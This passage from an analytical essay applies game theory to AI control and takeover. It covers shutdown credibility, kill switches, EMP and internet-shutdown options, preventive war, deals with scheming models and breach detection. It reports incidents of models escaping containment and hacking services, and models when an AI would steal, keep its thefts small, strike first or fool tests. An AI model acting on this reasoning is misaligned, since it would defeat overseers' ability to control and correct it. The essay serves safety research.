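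Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but lose influence. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 20%. People are then twice as rich, perhaps because they own shares in AI companies or receive a basic income, but AI systems control four times as much spending. If land prices also rose tenfold, people's doubled income would buy only a fifth as much land as before. In absolute disempowerment, competition with AI systems for land, energy and raw materials leaves people struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

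Income from capital or redistribution could therefore replace wages for a long time, which is the best economic reply to the argument. But this income would not restore people's bargaining position. Workers can harm whoever needs their labour by withholding it, whereas shareholders and recipients of a basic income depend on others continuing to respect their claims.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios depict societies sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People interpret new technologies, form movements for and against them, and change how they are used. He expects the approach of very advanced AI to provoke major social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

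This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't claim that opposition would succeed, and the conflicts he foresees could do serious harm. The opposition's chances would depend heavily on timing. Workers can bargain hard over automation while employers still need them, but rising incomes might give them little reason to during that time.

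## Which human threats against an AI are credible

A strike is only one way for people to make an AI pay for a breach. They could also switch it off, disable the networks it uses or destroy something it wants. Such a threat can deter an AI only if it meets three conditions:

1. Humans can carry it out.
2. They could still carry it out after the AI had made its first move.
3. They would choose to carry it out once the breach had happened.

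In game theory, a threat's credibility depends only on whether the threatener would choose to carry it out, not on whether they would still be able to. But an AI planning a serious breach might begin by taking away humans' ability to respond.

A fourth condition is that the threat must leave the AI worse off than it would otherwise expect to be. This follows from Salib and Goldstein's point that legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. Even an obedient AI might expect to be replaced, since an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent.

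Suppose survival is worth 10 to an AI, shutdown is worth 0, and a breach would add 2 if the AI survived it. Suppose also that humans shut down 60 percent of the systems that commit a breach. If they also shut down 10 percent of the well-behaved ones, behaving well is worth 9 and the breach is worth 4.8, so the threat deters the breach. If they shut down 55 percent of the well-behaved ones, behaving well is worth only 4.5, and the AI does better by committing the breach. Humans could then restore deterrence by sparing more of the well-behaved systems, without punishing breaches more harshly.

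### When punishment is worth its cost

Thompson models the choice to punish in the simplest version of his zinc example, in which the AI can't evade sanctions. The AI first decides whether to buy or steal the zinc. After a theft, humans can accept the loss or spend resources to recover the zinc and penalise the AI, perhaps by capping its electricity and computing power or cutting off its internet access. Humans will impose the penalty only if doing so leaves them better off than accepting the loss, and the AI can work out in advance whether it would.

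Suppose the theft does humans 10 units of harm. If shutting the AI down would do them 4, they would do it, so the AI trades instead of stealing. If the AI runs the country's payments, deliveries and hospitals, a shutdown might do 50. Humans would then put up with the theft, so the AI steals. The off switch works equally well in both cases, and the second threat isn't credible only because humans depend on the AI. Each business that comes to rely on the AI makes a shutdown more harmful for everyone, but suffers only a small part of the harm from weaker deterrence. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

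Repeated dealings can make the threat credible again. Suppose an AI that got away with one theft would take another 10 in every later round, and that a single shutdown would prevent this. At δ = 0.9, the later losses are worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 today, so humans do better to shut the AI down and lose 50 once. At δ = 0.5, the later losses are worth only 10, and humans would give in. The threat is therefore credible only if humans are patient enough, and a government that faces an election in a few months may not be.

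It also depends on what the shutdown costs and achieves. At δ = 0.9, humans would do better to accept the thefts in any of these cases:

- The shutdown deters the AI for only three rounds, so it prevents later losses of about 24.
- The economy loses a further 6 in every later round because it has to manage without the AI. The total cost is then 50 + 54 = 104.
- The AI takes only 4 a round, so the later losses are worth 36.

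An AI that understood this would keep its thefts small.

A threat can deter an AI that isn't sure humans will carry it out. Suppose the AI gets 3 by trading, 5 from an unpunished theft and −5 from a punished one. It does better to trade if the chance of punishment is above 20 percent, so even humans who would probably back down could deter it. The chance would have to be higher if the AI had more to gain from theft. If an unpunished theft were worth 50, it would have to be above about 85 percent.

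Humans can also reduce what they lose by punishing an AI. If spare systems and trained staff cut their loss in a shutdown from 50 to 8, the threat would be credible even in a single round.

### Shutdown and the halts of 2026

A threat to shut down an AI is most credible while the AI runs only on its developer's computers and few people depend on it. In 2026, AI companies showed they were willing to halt work at this stage, even at some loss to themselves.

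In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed for longer its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In September, OpenAI paused training again after experimental models reached the internet from a restricted environment. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

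Anthropic has delayed training a model without an incident prompting it to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads the company, announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

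Governments may be less willing than companies to pause AI development. After OpenAI paused training in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Companies also need a reliable way to stop a model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes protections that include containment during research and close monitoring of models in internal use. The company's central stop system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system can keep working when other systems fail and that it stops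 the models' output if it goes down itself, so an AI would gain nothing by simply crashing it. But the system covers OpenAI's own research computers and could not stop a copy running somewhere else.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to act. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes rules that would make this decision easier. According to a Chinese news report by 卜淑情, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, training would pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time, and any senior reviewer could veto a run. A national government might take much longer to decide. In an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants playing senior US officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to work out what it meant, discuss the options and recommend a response.

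The halts of 2026 were precautions by developers, not punishments. OpenAI stopped training to improve its safeguards, and Anthropic's delay did not follow a breach. A halt that would happen however an AI behaved gives it no reason to change its behaviour. These halts also interrupted training rather than services that hospitals or banks relied on. They show that companies will give up weeks of progress, but they are weak evidence that a government would shut down a system its economy needed.

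The threat of shutdown is harder to carry out if an AI has copies in several countries. Every government would have to act, and each would prefer to leave it to the others, since a country that kept its copy running would gain business from those that did not. A temporary shutdown is also a mild penalty for a patient AI. Losing ten rounds removes about 65 percent of an AI's expected total payoff at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, but less than 10 percent at δ = 0.99.

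The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes kill switches as leverage over an AI that has escaped its developers. In its scenario, the AI has not designed a more capable successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. This uncertainty might keep the AI near human level for some time. People would have much less time to use their leverage against an AI that had solved this problem or could improve itself without changing its goals.

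### Withheld labour

An AI can't stop a strike by seizing a control room, because millions of people can each refuse to work. A few of them have far more leverage than the rest. If the AI relied on human technicians to run its power stations and repair its processors, those technicians could hurt it badly by staying at home. But the AI could also afford to pay such a small group very well, and might need to persuade only some of them to keep working.

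A threat to strike against an AI is credible only if the strikers can live without what the AI supplies. People who grow their own food can refuse to work for longer than people who depend on the AI for food deliveries. An AI that took over more of the economy could therefore weaken a strike by making people more dependent on it, even if it still needed their labor just as much. Once it could maintain its own machines, a strike would no longer threaten it.

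### Disabling networks and infrastructure

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world, can function without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale. He examines three responses that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He does not address deterrence, but his findings show how much of a threat these responses would pose to an AI.

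The most drastic threat is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Power grids could suffer severe damage, so the attack might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate.

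Vermeer thinks it is probably impossible to know how well the pulses would work without trying them. This uncertainty might deter a cautious AI, since it could not be sure of surviving. It would also make humans hesitate, because if the AI survived, they would have crippled the computers, communications and power supplies they needed to fight it.

The second possibility is to shut down the global internet, which has no central switch. Humans could stop the servers at the top of the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory at all. Physically disconnecting networks would be more thorough, but they exchange traffic at more than 1,500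 sites, and there are also hundreds of undersea cables, satellite links and private connections. Vermeer judges that nobody could cut them all quickly enough.

A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. The AI would still exist afterwards, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

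Finally, Vermeer considers AI tools that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt down its copies. These would do less damage to human infrastructure than the other options, and he thinks they are more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The tools might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to find computers where it could. But they might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, and humans could lose control of them too.

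People might use measures such as exploding nuclear weapons in space if they faced extinction, but they would be very unlikely to do so over a theft. Vermeer suggests that if they could identify a particular target, they would probably do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region. Both threats might do little to deter an AI that had spread too widely for local power cuts to work but had committed only modest breaches.

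Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, so that many governments could take quick local action together. Such plans could make the threat more credible, because the threatened response would do less damage and humans would be more willing to use it.

### Retaliation after a takeover

In nuclear strategy, a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a surprise attack. The standard example is submarines hidden at sea, which could still launch their missiles after an enemy had destroyed every airfield and missile silo. A country that kept all its weapons at a few known sites could also threaten terrible damage, but an enemy might remove the threat by striking first.

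Human threats against an AI often depend on means the AI could disable. For example, if an AI could disable its off switch, its owners' threat to use the switch would give it a reason to act early. By contrast, a threat that humans could still carry out after the AI had won would reduce the value of winning.

In the takeover condition, an AI gets 3 per round from cooperation, g per round from a successful attack and nothing from a failed one, so it will attack if its chance of success is above 3/g. Suppose humans could permanently destroy part of the prize after losing.

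| Share of the prize humans would destroy | Chance of success needed if victory is worth 5 | Chance of success needed if victory is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 90% | never worth attacking | 0.03 |
| 99% | never worth attacking | 0.3 |

Retaliation is a powerful deterrent when the AI would gain only moderately from winning. If victory is worth 5, humans need to be able to destroy only 40 percent of that value to deter even an AI that is certain to win. If victory is worth 1,000, they need to be able to destroy 99.7 percent.

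The obvious threat is to destroy resources that both sides want, such as power stations, chip factories and data centres. Before a takeover, humans would be reluctant to do this because they need these resources too. They would have less reason to hold back after losing control of them, but the AI would then guard the sites, and it could discourage attacks by leaving people enough to live on that they still had something to lose. It could also rebuild, and temporary losses do little to deter a patient AI.

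Nuclear submarines deter attack because they can survive a first strike and retaliate, and humans have no obvious equivalent to use against an AI. The electromagnetic pulses Vermeer considers would come from weapons that might survive an AI's first move, but the pulses would also hurt people and might not disable the AI. He excludes conventional strikes on power and computing infrastructure from his main analysis because they would be hard to carry out globally.

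The closest substitute may be to make AI systems depend on continued human action. Suppose an AI's processors stopped working unless people renewed their permission every week. If the AI killed or imprisoned those people, its processors would stop without anyone having to survive the attack or decide to retaliate. OpenAI's stop system applies the same principle on a small scale by halting the models if the stop system itself fails. Human control of the AI's power supply could have a similar effect, as long as the AI could not run the supply itself.

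This arrangement is risky even if the AI never attacks, because an administrative mistake could switch off hospitals and power grids if they ran on the same processors. If such a mistake caused a loss of 50 and had a 10 percent chance of happening each round, the expected loss would be 5 a round, more than the 3 that cooperation is worth in the usual table. People would be tempted to remove the safeguard from the systems they depended on most. The arrangement would also stop working once the AI could make its own processors or force people to renew its permission.

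More resilient societies could rely on such safeguards. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems and the industries behind them more resilient, and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The paper is concerned with other states, but resilience could also help against a hostile AI. If hospitals could run by hand for a month and governments could communicate without the internet, a shutdown would do less harm and the threat of one would be easier to believe.

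## Promises made while the balance of power is shifting

Humans and an AI that could badly damage each other would both gain by agreeing on terms instead of fighting. But the AI may become much stronger within a few years of the agreement. Political scientists have modeled such shifts in power between states and identified when a side that expects to grow weaker does better to fight at once.

### The bargaining model of war

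War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that states fight instead of agreeing to the terms a war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources. Suppose the resources yield 100 in every round and the loss is permanent, so the winner gets the remaining 80 each round. If the odds are even, both sides prefer to war any division that gives humans more than 40 and less than 60. The range moves if one side is stronger, but it is always 20 wide because war would destroy 20 a round.

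According to Fearon, rational parties miss this range for essentially two reasons. (He also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, but thinks that side payments can usually settle them.)

One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 0.8, each expects 64 from war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. With milder overconfidence, at 0.6 each, both expect 48 and an even split still satisfies them. The range of acceptable divisions disappears only when the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. Talking may not clear up the disagreement, because each side gets better terms by seeming stronger than it is. Proving real strength can also mean revealing how a side would win; for example, an AI that demonstrated a way into the power grid would show people which fault to repair.

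The other reason is a commitment problem. A bargain would leave both sides better off, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and the other knows this. Fearon's simplest case is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't help them, "no matter how far the shadow of the future extends", because the victim of a breach would be dead and unable to retaliate.

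In the example, suppose that whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7. Each side could then expect 56 by attacking first, so again no division satisfies both. The range of divisions that both would accept vanishes once the first attacker's chance of winning is above 0.625. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but he finds no sign that they thought it made every settlement worthless. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the range and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

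### The side in decline

A commitment problem can also arise when neither side gains by striking first, if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the human chance of winning is 0.5 now but will fall to 0.1 in the next round and stay there. War now is still worth 40 a round to humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole 100 in the first round. From the second round on, war would be worth only 0.1 × 80 = 8 a round to them, so the AI will offer them about 8 and they will accept.

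| Rounds in all | War now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 108 |
| 3 | 120 | 116 |
| 5 | 200 | 132 |
| 10 | 400 | 172 |

Over two rounds, humans do better with peace, but over three or more they do better by fighting. The AI would promise them 45 a round forever to prevent the war, and both sides would be better off if it kept that promise. But once it was stronger, it would have no reason to give them more than 8.

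Fearon stresses that the declining side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later and does not expect the other side to attack. People could therefore have a reason to attack an AI even if they were sure it would never start a war. An AI that foresaw this might try to strike first.

The result depends partly on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses a version in which the declining side does. Humans would then offer the AI 72 a round, which is what it could expect from war, and keep the other 28. These terms are better for humans, who would do equally well from war and peace over six rounds and better from war over seven or more. If the rounds never end, war is better for humans when their discount factor is above about 0.65 in Fearon's version and 0.83 in Powell's. Patience makes conflict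 more attractive here, as it does in the takeover condition.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. When the sides are very patient, war follows if the rising side's expected payoff from fighting increases in one round by more than the war would destroy. In the example, the AI's expected payoff increases by 32, from 40 to 72, while a war would destroy 20. If the AI's chance of winning had risen by 25 percentage points or less, its expected payoff would have increased by no more than 20.

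Whether humans prefer peace depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. Suppose humans make the offers and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. If the AI's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 in a single round, peace gives humans an average of 35.2 a round, so they prefer war, which gives them 40. If the chance rises by 0.1 in each of four rounds, peace gives them 52.8, because they can keep the whole yield for those four rounds. The AI accepts this because it expects a large share afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.99, though, those four rounds add little to the average, and humans would still fight.

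The AI might prevent the war by limiting its own growth. If it made the offers and could reliably hold its chance of winning at about 0.58, humans with a discount factor of 0.9 would have no reason to fight. The AI would average 60 a round instead of the 40 it could expect from war. Fearon sees something like this in classical European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were supposed to let their rivals gain some too. An AI's promise to stop improving would not be enough on its own, because humans have to be able to check the limit and the AI has to be unable to remove it later.

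Historical cases give some reason for caution about the model. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was growing too strong, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but does not think it was enough to cause the war.

### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He concludes that war with such systems is a serious risk even if both sides act rationally. He leaves out much stronger systems, because they would lose too little in a war for the model to apply.

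Goldstein expects unusually large disagreements about who would win. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new conditions. Humans and AI systems may also analyse the same evidence differently. But uncertainty about the odds is not enough to cause a war, since both sides might be unsure and still make similar estimates. His stronger point is that many people may refuse to see AI systems as opponents, and so treat human victory as certain. They would then expect the full 80 from war and leave the AI only 20, but an AI that put its own chance of winning above 0.25 would want more.

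Power shifts seem to be the more serious problem, because they can lead to war even when nobody has misjudged anything. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. Goldstein adds that some of the most likely subjects for negotiation would themselves shift power. An AI would be stronger in every later negotiation if humans let it improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off switch.

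A concession of this kind need not lead to war. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. The states never fight as long as they can transfer the territory in pieces small enough to change the odds of winning only gradually. In Powell's own version, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, it is certain only when a single transfer changes those odds by at least 25 percentage points. This is encouraging for computing power, which can change hands in small amounts, but an off switch can't be conceded gradually because it either works or doesn't.

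Goldstein's third concern is how destructive a war would become. He describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. It makes sense for a side to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. In human wars, focal points such as coastlines, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians help each side expect the other to hold back. They work largely because each side can retaliate in kind if the other violates them. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

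His remedies follow from these causes:

- To reduce disagreement about the odds, people could measure militarily relevant abilities better, hold war games and build AI systems that weigh evidence as humans do.
- To slow power shifts, they could cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict the use of AI to improve AI.
- To supply focal points, they could separate military from civilian systems, give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publish "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster.
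- To make peace more attractive and war less likely in general, they could trade with AI systems and give them a part in democratic institutions.

Some of these remedies conflict with each other. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AI a base that humans couldn't easily reach, which would itself shift power. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they find it hard to act together. That might make it equally hard for them to make and keep a joint promise. The cap on capabilities addresses the commitment problem most directly, but it would have to bind the companies and governments that profit from stronger AI, as well as the AI systems themselves.

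### A young AI's promise

If humans didn't strike early, they would have to rely on the AI's word. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a deal between humans and a young AI that doesn't care about them in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans could still shut the AI down, but they let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future humans would consider wonderful.

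Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the superintelligence would not keep its promise. For the evolutionary reasons they give, it probably wouldn't have anything like a human sense of honour, and nobody could punish it any more. The young AI might have been sincere, but they compare its promise to one made at age four, which few adults feel obliged to keep. In the bargaining model, the human chance of winning falls to zero here, so the least that the AI has to offer also falls to zero.

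History partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist. But they kept other treaties, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that many rulers generously rewarded supporters they no longer needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI could make a promise that bound its later self, humans could not tell it from an AI that was lying or mistaken about itself. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if at least 80 percent of the cars work. A clever seller who notices that the buyer can't tell will offer the broken ones. Similarly, an AI that would keep its word to a partner who can check has no reason to keep it to one who can't. The AI could offer humans tools for checking,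 but humans would have to trust those tools.

How much humans need to trust an AI's promise depends on what they would get by refusing the deal. If refusal is worth 40 a round, a kept promise 60 and a broken one 0, they should accept only if they think the AI is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more desperate case, in which a company and its AI know that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. As they point out, having no alternative doesn't make a promise more reliable, but it does lower the reliability that humans need. If refusal were worth nothing, even a small chance that the AI was honest could justify the deal. The deal would be much harder to justify if humans could still stop the competitor.

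### Programs that read each other's code

Promises are easier to enforce between agents that can read each other's minds. Game theorists study a version of this in which each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before moving. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

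The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who instead submits a program that defects gets 1. This works even if the players meet only once, because the other side responds to a breach in the same round. But the program is fragile, since one extra space in either copy would make both sides defect.

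FairBot, a program that researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, studied in 2014, avoids this weakness. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will cooperate instead of getting stuck waiting for each other. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates, even if different people wrote the two programs in different programming languages.

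A third design, which needs no proofs, cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one will almost certainly cooperate outright, which ends the chain and leads both to cooperate. A program that always defects would get 5 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, which is less than the 3 that each side gets from mutual cooperation.

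People can't yet make promises in this way. A human has no source code for an AI to read. Humans could appoint a program to act for them, but someone would still have to understand the AI, and researchers only partly understand how the billions of numbers in a modern AI system work together. Humans would also have to predict what the AI would do once it became far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that two superintelligences could make such promises to each other, or could together build a third that both trusted and hand it power a little at a time. They might then keep their promises to each other and break those they had made to people.

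Being able to read each other's minds would not guarantee fair terms either. A folk theorem for program equilibrium allows the same range of payoffs as the folk theorems for repeated games, including very unequal divisions. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. In his model, AI systems can begin with partial commitments, such as a strong norm of impartiality in a published description of how an AI should behave, and add to them as they learn more about each other. He warns that they may still lock in incompatible demands and end up in conflict.

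Humans and an AI could also proceed in stages. For example, humans might give the AI a little more computing power each year, provided it had kept the previous year's terms. They could respond to a breach until one of these increases made the AI too powerful for them to do so. After that, they would depend on its goodwill, and an AI that meant to break its word would wait until then.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, might help more. Suppose one AI in five would keep its promise, and a test passes 90 percent of those AIs and 10 percent of the rest. About 69 percent of the AIs that pass would keep their promise, just above the two-thirds that humans needed in the earlier example. Humans could then refuse to deal with the AIs that fail. Even an AI with no sense of honour would have a reason to become the kind that passes. But developers who trained a model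 until it passed might only be teaching it to fool the test. The test would also have to show how the AI would behave as a superintelligence, which is much harder than detecting whether it is lying now.

### Deals with early models

Deals that are completed before the balance of power changes have better prospects. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris published in June 2025, proposes paying misaligned AI systems to reveal themselves and cooperate. Its "early schemers" are systems that conspire against their developers but have little chance of taking over the world. A system strong enough to take over would probably refuse such a deal, but a weaker one may have no better option.

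The AI in this case is itself losing power, because it expects its developers to replace it with a stronger model. That model's goals may differ from the AI's as much as from the developers', so the AI may gain by helping humans control it. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests strengthening this motive by varying the training data, so that successive generations of misaligned AI are less likely to share goals. But as in the preventive-war example, an AI that expects to be replaced could also decide to attack while it still can, so a deal has to offer it more than it expects to gain by attacking.

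*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) sorts what humans might buy by how easily they could check whether they had received it. They could verify some evidence of misalignment immediately, such as a fault the AI had hidden in code. Useful research might take longer to check. A promise never to attempt a takeover would be the hardest to check, since humans might learn it was false only when it was too late. The post therefore recommends short deals that both sides can verify, rather than long-term promises. This largely rules out the most important promise, but evidence bought early could help people build safer successors.

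In experiments so far, offering to pay current models has had little effect on their behaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. In some cases they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

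Manifund's *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models* describes another small trial, in which incentives did not make models better at auditing other models for misalignment. Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, also began with simple offers to current models and planned more ambitious ones as the technology advanced.

These results are weak evidence about a future model that schemes. A model that already does its best can't be paid to do better, and a model that ignores money may want something else or may not believe that anyone will pay. Payment could also backfire. Transformer points out that a model offered $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming might conclude that it should scheme more and keep the evidence.

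### Reasons to doubt human promises

An AI has good reason to distrust human promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that humans routinely lie to AI systems in tests and have extensive control over what those systems see and believe. An AI offered a generous reward for confessing may reasonably suspect another test. Even if the offer is real, the AI usually can't own property or enforce a contract, so its developers could take the payment back, and a later management or government could cancel the deal.

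The less an AI trusts humans to keep a promise, the more they must offer it. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 5 percent chance of an escape worth 100 to it, so the attempt has an expected value of 5. If it is sure the humans will keep their promise, any offer above 5 is enough. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will, they must offer more than 10, and if it thinks the chance is 1 percent, more than 500. Humans may be unwilling to give that much, so distrust can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise have accepted.

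The problem also grows as humans gain power. Developers who are about to install much better safeguards will soon have less reason to keep promises they made when they needed the AI's help. Giving the AI something it can use immediately and that nobody can take back avoids much of this problem. This suits a system that wants computing time for a favourite task better than one that wants influence over the distant future.

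Several proposals are meant to make human promises easier to believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, argues that to negotiate credibly with AI systems, people should refrain from some kinds of lying to them. According to Transformer, Finnveden and his colleagues want companies to mark genuine offers with a tag they never use deceptively, and to compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. Companies could still test models with invented scenarios that don't carry the tag. But a model could trust the tag only if it could tell that the company had never misused it and had not simply trained the model to believe so.

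*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is fairly hopeful about this. An AI that does advanced AI research inside a company needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, including how well people can plant false beliefs in a model. It could therefore judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would cost the company more than paying. The post concedes that the company could also falsify the AI's experiments, and suggests holding back some research on implanting beliefs. That would have a drawback, since developers use the same methods to stop models from recognising safety tests.

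Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because it may have to admit that it is misaligned before it knows the terms. *Agenda*, a research plan for trade with partly misaligned systems, proposes a "negotiation box". Each side sends an AI delegate, the delegates bargain in a sealed environment, and their memories are wiped after they release only the result. Each side would need a delegate it could trust, so the box works only if people have already solved part of the problem of trust for at least one AI.

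Humans can keep their promises to AI without any new technology. In 2024 some users found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they offered it $2,000, which they had no intention of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this even though they think ChatGPT probably isn't sentient. They think people owe honesty to anyone they make a deal with, though they don't expect it to win a superintelligence's loyalty. With weaker systems, honesty may also have practical value, since a later model could learn from the public record whether the people offering it a deal had paid the previous model.

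## Detecting breaches when one side sees more than the other

A promise or threat can influence an AI only if someone would notice a breach. Most of the calculations so far assumed perfect monitoring, in which every player sees every past move. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines repeated games more broadly, so that before each new round a player sees some function of what everyone did. The player could get a complete log, an alarm that sometimes fails, or a complaint months later.

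### Missed and late detection

Suppose humans notice an AI's breach with probability q, and defect forever once they do. The breach gains the AI T − R immediately. If humans notice, the AI loses R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. If they don't, cooperation continues as before. The AI does at least as well by cooperating when

qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, this condition becomes 18q ≥ 2, so humans need to notice only about 11 percent of breaches. If a single breach yields 20 instead of 5, they need to notice 94 percent. Spot checks can therefore prevent breaches with small payoffs, but they are much less effective against breaches with large ones.

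Now suppose humans always notice, but respond only k rounds after the first breach. The AI collects T in each of those k rounds and P in every later one, so humans can deter it when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, deterrence works with a delay of six rounds but fails with seven.

| Payoff from a breach (T) | Chance of detection needed, with no delay | Longest delay that still deters, if detection is certain |
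|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 6 rounds |
| 10 | 0.39 | 2 rounds |
| 20 | 0.94 | 1 round (punishment comes next round) |
| 22 | none suffices | none |

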